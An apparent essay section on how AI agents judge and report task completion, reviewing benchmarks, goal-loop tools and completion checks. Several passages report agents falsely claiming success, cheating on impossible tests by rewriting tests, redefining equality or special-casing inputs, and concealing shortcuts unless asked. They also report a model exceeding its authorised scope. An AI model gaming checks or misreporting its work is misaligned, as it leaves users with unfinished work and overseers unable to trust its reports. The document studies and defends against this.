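Wang and colleagues' main experiment used a public test in which an agent helps a simulated phone company customer. In one run, the customer's connection had to reach at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 and then called the tool that ends the task, so the runtime stopped.

To find out how often agents misjudge their progress, the researchers instructed them to end every message to the customer with a label for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. For each message, the researchers replayed the conversation so far in a fresh copy of the simulation and worked out the correct label before looking at the agent's. The simulation cannot distinguish the first two stages, so they accepted either of those labels until the agent had changed something.

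Eleven models attempted all 114 tasks. Four of them added the label to at most about a tenth of their messages. The table gives the share of correct labels for five of the other seven.

| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
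| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

GPT-6 Astra put all its labels inside extra formatting, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so with about a third of them. The table shows their results after the researchers removed the formatting. The researchers' original program could not read any of Astra's labels, so in the middle of a task, a runtime that depended on them would have had no usable reports from the most accurate model.

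The older models mislabeled the agent's stage partway through the task. Among the five models that did worst at this point, 82 to 90% of the wrong labels were for a stage the agent had already left, and the rest marked completion too soon. An outdated label usually does less harm because the loop continues.

The newer models label the middle stages of a task accurately but are slow to label it completed. When they mislabelled a completed task, they always chose an earlier stage. Some of these labels may not be mistakes. In 20 of the tasks, the correct ending was to transfer the customer to a human. Astra never labelled these tasks completed after the transfer, and the customer's problem was still unsolved. In the other tasks, it never used the label before the customer had confirmed the fix, and a careful human agent might wait for that too. The researchers identified these confirmations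 only by keywords, so they cannot be sure why Astra waited.

As with the American and NATO definitions of an end state, "done" might mean either that the agent has finished its part or that the problem is solved.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers wrote scripted conversations, including one about moving a meeting, and stopped them after the first of two steps. In one version they also removed the tool for the second step and added a note that another system would handle it. Across nine models, this change raised false claims of completion from 6% to 64% of responses, although the second step was unfinished in both versions. The models may have used "completed" to mean that nothing was left for them to do.

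After six models wrongly labelled a half-finished task as completed, the researchers asked them the same question 820 more times, and they answered "completed" every time.

In the scripted conversations, the larger problem was missing reports. The seven models in the main comparison reported correctly between 0 and 35% of the time after the first step, and between 54 and 98% after the last. When they failed, they mostly left out the label or called the next tool instead of reporting. Including the correct stage in the prompt hardly helped, so not knowing the stage is unlikely to be the main cause. A user who wanted the meeting moved would not mind if the agent skipped the report and continued the task, but the omission would be a problem for a runtime that relies on reports.

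The design of the test also has a large effect. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bishop and others, in which people judged the progress estimates of agents that operate phones and computers through their screens. On 40 tasks, the agents were right about completion 97% of the time and about progress 87% of the time.

### Household tasks in simulation

In the phone-company test, the agent could ask the customer whether the fix had worked. The agents in *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had no such help. The study tested 20 models on 1,000 short tasks in simulated homes, such as finding an object, opening a fridge or checking whether a microwave was closed. The agent saw one camera image per step and never learned whether an action had worked. It had 5 to 40 steps, depending on the task, and had to end by reporting success or failure, or the state of an object if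 the task asked for that.

A program then scored each attempt twice. One score recorded whether the goal held in the simulated home when the attempt ended, and the other also required a correct report. The models Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 40.4% and 39.9% of the tasks. When a correct report was also required, their scores were 37.1% and 17.4%.

Most of that difference came from InternVL3.5-38B not stopping. It reached the goal in 399 tasks but never submitted a report in 201 of them. In most of those, it kept moving around the house until its steps ran out. Bi and colleagues' formal definition of a termination miss would exclude these cases, because there was no final answer to continue from. Ending every attempt with an automatic report of success would have raised the model's score from 17.4% to 29.1%.

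Other models made the opposite mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly reported success in 650 of the 1,000 tasks, and in 88% of those cases it had made no progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to the target nor changed any relevant object. Across the ten models the researchers examined most closely, 65 to 88% of false success reports came after no progress. The agents may have misread the images or reported success just to end the task. Chen and colleagues can't tell which, though the agents could always have reported failure instead.

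When models reported correctly, they did so on average within one or two steps of reaching the goal. The main problems were therefore false reports and missing reports, rather than slow recognition.

The instructions warned agents not to claim success just because things looked right. When Chen and colleagues removed the warning for 20 versions of the openly available models, the share of tasks with a correct ending changed by less than five percentage points for each version. In another experiment, they told the agents after each action whether they had been too far from an object or had hit an obstacle. The share of correct endings rose by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, already the best model. It rose by less than one point for Claude Sonnet 4, which made far fewer false reports but ran out of steps in more of its attempts.

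Several newer models have appeared since this test. The test conditions were also unusually poor, because the agents could not tell whether they had bumped into a wall, and few people would deploy a robot with that limitation. The more lasting finding is the gap between doing the work and reporting on it, since two models that did the work equally well gave very different reports.

### False success claims in robot manipulation

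*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 25 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, such as stacking objects or passing something from one hand to the other. The agent looked at camera images, wrote programs that moved the arms, and revised them when something went wrong. It ended an attempt by calling a "done" tool and stating whether it had succeeded. A hidden verifier then judged the attempt, and the agent never saw the verdict. Nine combinations of a model and its surrounding software made three attempts at each task, with success rates from 2.7% to 73.3%.

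The table sets the claims against the verifier's judgment for the three strongest combinations. The last row is calculated from Lyu and colleagues' counts.

| | GPT-6 Astra with Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5 with the researchers' software | Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of 75 | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Failed, agent claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
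| Failed, agent admitted it | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Failed, agent made no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Share of all success claims that were false | 5% | 27% | 27% |

Someone who hands a task to an agent doesn't know whether the attempt failed, so the last row matters most to them. About one in 19 of Astra's reports of success were false, compared with about one in four of Opus 5's. The counts are small enough that one more false claim by Astra would have raised its rate from 5% to 7%.

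The share of success reports that are wrong also depends on how hard the tasks are. Astra claimed success in 98% of its successful attempts and 15% of its failures. Suppose it kept those rates on harder tasks, where it succeeded only one time in five. In 100 attempts, it would make about 20 true claims and 12 false ones, so more than a third of its success reports would be wrong. So a low share of false reports on easy tasks is weak evidence that the same agent's reports on hard tasks can be trusted.

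A robot can complete every movement its program orders and still fail, for instance because the object slipped from the gripper, just as a fleet can sweep every mine and merchant ships may still stay away. The agent then has to judge from the camera images whether it got the result it wanted. The three combinations often had trouble with this final part of a task, and more than half of their failures came after the robot had reached the right place.

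In the robot tasks, Astra wrongly reported failure in only one of its 55 successful attempts, although in the phone-company test it had labelled fewer than half of the finished tasks as completed. The robot tasks had no customer who might still confirm the fix, and the instructions told the agent to stop once the task was complete. The same model can therefore look hesitant in one test and decisive in another, depending on what counts as done and whether someone else might confirm it.

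Every attempt in which these three combinations made no claim ended when the agent reached a limit on tool calls or time. In four of these attempts, the robot had already succeeded, but the agent had not said so. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 reached a limit in 69 of its 75 attempts. When a limit ended an attempt, the user got no statement of whether the task was finished.

### What these tests can show about open-ended work

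Every task in these experiments had a goal that a program could check, such as a connection speed, an open fridge or an object in the right place, so the researchers could count how often agents falsely claimed to have finished. If a company asks an agent to improve its customer service, no program can check whether it has succeeded. Two managers might disagree about whether the agent's claim to have finished was false, and the error rate would depend on which manager judged it.

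The measured rates of misreporting could be too high or too low for office work, and these experiments don't show which. They could be too high because the simulated robots had to work from camera images, often with little other feedback. An agent that writes software can run its program, read the error messages and try again, and even two simple signals helped some of the household agents a good deal. The rates could be too low because the robots had clear goals, and a vague goal gives an agent more results that it could pass off as success.

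Carrying on too long is even harder to measure. Once the lamp was on, every further step the household agents took was wasted. An agent told to make a program faster can usually find another small improvement, so it has no definite point at which to stop. Making a program faster is one of Rittel and Webber's problems with no stopping rule.

In long software projects, automatic tests can check part of the goal, but a program can pass them and still not do what its users need. The agent evaluations above were short, with at most 40 steps in the household tasks, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours or days and judge their own progress.

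Wang and colleagues describe a small study by Park and Choi (2026) that followed a single long-running agent as it repeatedly tried to improve its results. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but most cycles showed no measured gain. One agent is far too few to give a general rate, but the pattern recalls the generals in Afghanistan who each promised a decisive year. Park and Choi could detect the false claims only because they measured the results separately from the agent's account.

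## Writing and checking the completion condition of a delegated AI task

Telling an agent what to achieve does not by itself give it a reason to stop. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, illustrated this in a 2017 talk at Google with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods.

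In the transcript of his MIRI talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares treats the broom as a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program looks for actions with a high expected score. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the same example in an earlier MIRI talk, *AI Alignment*, and remarked that such a score seems harmless.

Once the cauldron is full, more water adds nothing to the broom's score, but the broom can never be certain that it is full. There might be a slow leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. The score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, so the expected score equals the probability that it is full, and another bucket can nearly always raise that probability a little. A broom that is 99.9% sure and has buckets to spare will therefore fetch one more. Soares concluded that maximising the expected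 score turns a limited goal into an open-ended one.

Mickey's score also left out most of what he cared about. Soares sketched a fuller version that subtracts 10 for a flooded workshop and a million for a death, and said the real list would be much longer.

### When another step is worth taking

The broom continues because buckets cost it nothing. If actions have a cost, an agent should take another step only while

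added probability of success × value of success > cost of the step.

Suppose success is worth 1 and each round of checking removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. Raising confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 is worth 0.09, raising it to 0.999 is worth another 0.009, and the round after that is worth 0.0009. If checking uses no resources, the agent never stops. If each round uses resources worth 0.02, the agent does one round and stops at 0.99, because the next would add only 0.009. If each round uses resources worth 0.002, it stops at 0.999. A government can make the same comparison when deciding whether to fight for another year.

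The penalty for continuing has to include possible damage as well as effort. If another bucket has a 1% chance of flooding the workshop, and a flood counts as a loss of 10, the expected loss is 0.1 before counting the effort of carrying the water. That is already too much for a broom that is 90% sure the job is done.

Applying the rule also requires numbers that people seldom have. An agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded will stop at once, and few users assign a value to success. Developers mostly use cruder methods, such as written conditions, spending limits and requirements for evidence.

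Today's agents don't calculate an expected score for every action, and many stop too early, but some go past sensible limits. OpenAI tested whether a model would go beyond its intended scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when run without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and that the model GPT-6 Astra never did.

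### A written condition and a separate judge

OpenAI added a command called /goal to its coding agent, Codex, on 30 April 2026. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes a loop that runs until Codex judges the goal complete or uses up its budget of tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure usage. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a command of the same name. Both companies describe the stopping point much as a military planner would. The template in OpenAI's *Follow a goal* has a blank for a "verifiable end state", and Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* uses the same phrase to describe work that suits the command.

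A Claude Code user types a condition, for example that all tests in a certain folder pass. After each turn, a small, fast model that is separate from the working agent reads the condition and the conversation so far, and judges the condition "not yet met", "met" or "impossible". If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent continues and uses the model's reason as guidance. Either of the other verdicts ends the run, and the program records "impossible" as a failure. Without an "impossible" verdict, an agent with an unreachable condition could keep working until its user noticed.

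OpenAI says Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition", so the decision depends heavily on the agent's own reports. Wang and colleagues found such reports unreliable at some stage of the task for almost every model they tested. A separate judge is safer, but Claude Code's judge runs no commands and opens no files. It can detect that the agent never showed a test result, but it may miss that the agent tested the wrong copy of the program. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. Foreign advisers in Afghanistan also started from figures supplied by the units they were rating, but they could visit those units.

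Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, the manual for an agent called Hermes, describes a stricter check. The user can add "quality gates", ordinary commands that must succeed before the judge model gives a verdict. If a gate fails, Hermes sends the error message back to the agent as its next instruction. By default, if the gate still fails after three retries, the run pauses until a person steps in.

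Hermes users can also split a goal into five parts: the outcome, the proof, what must not change, which files and tools are in scope, and when to stop and ask. Without these parts, the judge can only check a loose description. Nous Research instructs the judge to be conservative about declaring success, because the turn limit ends a run that wrongly continues, while a wrong declaration of success leaves the user with unfinished work and a message saying that it is finished.

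Engineers at the security company Trail of Bits found that goals worked best as "a set of specific success criteria, not a set of instructions". In one project, they had an agent write rules for spotting known security flaws in code. According to Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), each rule had to flag the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. A rule that flagged every program would have met only the first requirement.

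### Limits on time and money

A Claude Code user can add "or stop after 20 turns" to a condition. Hermes pauses after 20 turns by default, and the user can resume it with the counter reset to zero. *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows*, from Amazon's cloud computing division AWS, recommends that every long-running agent start with a success criterion, limits on tokens and time, and triggers for ending work that has become pointless. It also recommends that the agent pause at set points, such as after planning, so that someone can decide whether to continue, change or end the work.

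An agent's token budget has to cover any helpers it starts. If an agent with a limit of one million tokens starts five helpers and gives each the same limit, the six together can use six million. If it uses 400,000 itself and gives the helpers the remaining 600,000 to share, the total stays within one million.

### Evidence-carrying termination

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, takes the verdict away from models altogether. An agent may finish only by submitting a certificate, and an ordinary program checks it. The program compares three records:

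V(C, E, R) ∈ {complete, continue}.

R is a list of requirements, written before the run, that states every answer the task needs and what counts as evidence for each. E is a ledger with a receipt for each tool call. C is the agent's certificate, which gives the value of each answer, the receipts that support it and the calculation that produced it.

Suppose a shopkeeper asks for the total refunds in March. The agent finds refunds of $40, $25 and $10 and submits a certificate that gives the total as $75 and cites the receipts and the operation "sum". The program checks that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger and that no required answer is missing. It checks that the cited receipts exist, came from successful calls and concern this shop in March, and that the requirements permit a sum. Then it adds up the figures itself. If any check fails, the program returns a code for the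 reason and the agent has to continue.

Liu tested the method on 48 invented tasks of six types, such as looking up a value or comparing two dates. He created one correct version of each and eight versions with a stopping fault.

| Stopping fault | What it would be in the refund task |
|---|---|
| Claim of completion without the answer | The agent reports that it is done and gives no total |
| Irrelevant evidence | It cites another shop's refunds |
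| Hidden error | The database responds normally, but the response contains an error message |
| Wrong scope | It adds up February |
| Partial answer | The shopkeeper also wanted the number of refunds |
| Altered value | It finds $75 and reports $85 |
| Forged reference | It cites a receipt that is not in the ledger |
| Needless repetition | It repeats a failing query although another would work |

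Liu kept 12 tasks for development, which left 36 tasks and 288 faulty versions for the main test. The evidence check accepted none of the 288 as complete. A stopping check taken from existing software accepted 252 and classified the other 36 as stuck. A language model that read the whole record accepted only 56, but it also rejected half of the 36 correct versions.

Liu designed the faults to match the checks, so the zero reveals little about unanticipated faults. A follow-up, in which the agent could continue after a refusal, is more informative. Liu ran 576 attempts on 24 new tasks, each starting once from a finished state and once from an unfinished one. In the main analysis, the existing software's full controller stopped too early in 40 of 66 attempts that began unfinished, while the evidence check never stopped too early. The check didn't keep agents from finishing either, since 97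 of 132 attempts ended with a supported answer, compared with 92 for the controller.

The check added almost one turn and about a quarter of a cent to each attempt. If one run in ten would otherwise stop too early, and the check catches all of those, it pays for itself whenever an early stop costs the user more than about 2.5 cents.

A certificate proves only that the answer follows from the recorded tool results. If the shop's database is missing a refund, a total of $75 still passes every check. So does a total that includes cancelled refunds, if nobody thought to exclude them. The method also needs answers that a program can recompute, so it would not work for a request to improve a company's documentation.

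### Meeting the condition without the result

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents programming tasks with tests altered to contradict the written description. In one case, a correct program returns 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. The instructions gave the description priority, so any agent that passed the tests had cheated.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks from large software projects, but on only 2.9% of the short puzzles. Some agents rewrote the tests. Others redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded, or made the program check for the test's input and return the expected answer.

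On puzzles whose tests contradicted each other, changing the prompt to tell GPT-5 to stop and explain any faulty test cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered honest scores. Letting agents end a run by flagging the task for a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% on the project tasks with contradictory tests, but it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

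*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) repeated the puzzle test in November with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Claude Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Sonnet had cheated 22 times on one set of 60 tasks. Adding "This session is recorded." to its instructions cut that to 6, and a sentence forbidding special cases for the tests cut it to 1. Its results on the possible tasks did not get worse.

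When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 instances of cheating. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 instances. A completion condition can therefore include a request for a final report on shortcuts and exceptions, which takes very little effort.

Agents also fall short on tasks that are possible. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave them 30 programs to build, from a 1,500-line data reader to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while the researchers held back tests that combined features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The gap is

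Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used. For programs under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, with an agent passing every visible test and no hidden one. Instead of a compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

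Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which is too strong, because an agent may honestly build features that turn out not to work together. Either way, a report that all tests passed means less as the project gets bigger. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but none eliminated it.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, explains why no single check is enough. Tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. A judge model covers more, but a strong agent can learn to fool it. Human review closely reflects what the user wants and is hard to fool, but it is too slow to use on everything. People also often can't say what they want until they see a result that lacks it, as Rittel and Webber found with planning problems.

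The Qwen team cut the share of tasks that a model solved by cheating from 28.57% to 0.56% by monitoring agents' behaviour and filtering out badly specified tasks. They expect any fixed check to fail eventually as models improve. Their evidence comes from training, in which a model practises against the same check many times. An agent given a single delegated task has far less opportunity to learn a check's weaknesses.

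### A task that ends: moving a project's tests

Suppose a company wants an agent to move its 412 automated tests to a new framework (the software that runs the tests and reports the results). If the completion condition is that all the tests pass in the new framework, the agent could meet it in several ways that would leave the company worse off.

| Shortcut | Check that rules it out |
|---|---|
| Leave out tests that are hard to convert | The new framework lists the same 412 test names, which a developer saved beforehand |
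| Mark failing tests as "skipped" | Only the nine tests that the team already skips may be skipped |
| Weaken a test until it always passes | The new tests catch every planted bug that the old ones catch |
| Change the program to suit a test | No file outside the test folder has changed |
| Run some of the tests and report on all of them | A script that the agent cannot edit runs everything |

To plant the bugs, a developer makes 20 copies of the program and puts one bug in each. If the old tests catch 17 of the bugs, the new tests must fail on the same 17 copies and pass on the intact program. Trail of Bits used this two-sided check.

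The developer also sets limits of 60 turns and $50, and tells the agent to stop and ask if it can make a test pass only by changing the program. The team keeps the old tests for a month in case it has to switch back. OpenAI likewise suggests that "done" might include a way to return to the old system.

Suppose the agent converts 409 tests, and the other three fail every few runs because they depend on an outside website. Another attempt would cost $6 and has perhaps a 10% chance of fixing them, and the team values the fix at $40. The attempt's expected value is $4, less than its cost, so the agent should stop and report the three exceptions. The developer can accept 409 tests, much as NATO's political leaders can accept less than the original end state, but the agent should not lower the completion condition itself.

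These checks can't show whether the new tests are readable, or whether the agent weakened them in ways the planted bugs don't reveal, so a person should read some of them. If the agent has weakened 21 of the 412 tests, a random sample of 20 would miss all 21 about a third of the time, and a sample of 60 would miss them about 3% of the time.

### A task that does not end: a support backlog

Anthropic lists working through a labelled backlog "until the queue is empty" as a good use of its goal command. OpenAI advises that a goal be "smaller than an open-ended backlog". Both are reasonable, because an agent can finish a fixed set of labelled problems but not an inbox that customers fill every day.

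Suppose customers send 40 messages a day and the agent can handle 60. If it starts with 200 in the queue, it clears them in ten days, and 40 more arrive the next day. If the completion condition were an empty queue, the run would end at an arbitrary moment. The agent could also meet that condition in a minute by closing every message unanswered.

The company needs a standard to maintain. It might require that 90% of messages get a useful reply within two days, that no message waits more than a week, and that no more than 5% of customers write again about the same problem. Each week a person reads 30 closed conversations, because counting replies doesn't measure whether they were useful.

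The standard also determines how long a healthy queue is. On average, the number of open messages equals the number arriving per day times the days each stays open. If 40 arrive a day and each stays open for a day and a half on average, about 60 will be open at any time, so a manager who sees 60 has no reason to worry. If a fault in the product doubles arrivals to 80 a day, the queue will grow by 20 a day even if the agent works perfectly. The agent should then tell the manager about the fault rather than send shorter replies.

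Each day's run can still end, for example when every message received before 8 a.m. has a reply or has been assigned to a named employee. A scheduler starts the next run the following morning. The budget might be $40 a day, including the cost of any helpers, and any messages left when it runs out go to staff.

The whole arrangement should lapse after three months unless the support manager renews it. Germany's parliament kept renewing its Afghan mandate for twenty years without agreeing on what would make it refuse, so the manager should write down the grounds for refusal at the start. The manager might refuse, for example, if the agent missed the standard in two of the three months, or if each solved problem cost more than it would have with an employee. If the arrangement lapses, the agent's last task is to hand over open conversations with notes, which corresponds to the transition at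 the end of a military campaign.

### Where the comparison with campaigns holds and where it fails

A manager who wants a backlog "under control" has set the same kind of vague goal as the officials who wanted "sustainable stability" in Afghanistan. An agent can ask what "under control" means or propose a number, but only someone with authority over the work can decide how much is enough.

When the NATO-led command in Kabul relaxed the requirements for its top rating of Afghan units, more units reached it. Similarly, an AI agent can raise a program's test pass rate by weakening a test, without improving the program.

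Other people also control some of the conditions in office work. A customer decides whether an agent's reply solved the problem, and a project's maintainers decide whether to accept its code change. A user can set two separate conditions for such tasks. The agent stops when it has done its part, for example when it has submitted a code change that passes the tests. The user closes the task only when the result is in place.

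The largest difference between a military campaign and an agent's task is that the task usually has no enemy. Insurgents could lie low until the foreign troops left, but a test suite's results don't change because a developer stops checking them. Security work is an exception because attackers adapt to defences, and so is customer support once customers learn that angry messages get refunds.

An agent can also question the person in charge much more easily than a general can. Schwarzkopf's list of objectives vanished in Washington, and Franks had to provoke his superiors to get decisions about governing Iraq. An agent's user can often answer in a minute. If there is a 10% chance that the agent has misunderstood the request, and redoing the work would cost $60, asking saves $6 on average, so it makes sense to ask if the interruption costs less than that. A user who is asleep can't answer,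 so an agent working overnight should have other parts of the task to continue with.

Developers can usually restart, too. They can discard a bad migration, return to the saved copy and run the agent again under a stricter condition. This lets them start with a rough condition and learn from the first result what the condition left out. Bush could not rerun the last day of the Gulf War with a clearer order about the Republican Guard. The American return to Iraq in 2014 was a restart of a kind, but it could not begin from the earlier situation because Mosul had already fallen.

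Some delegated work is just as hard to undo. An agent handling a support inbox sends messages that customers read, pays refunds and may delete records, and restoring a backup does not restore a customer's trust. For such work the user should set the completion conditions before the run begins, as a military planner would, and require a person's approval above a set amount, such as for any refund over $50.
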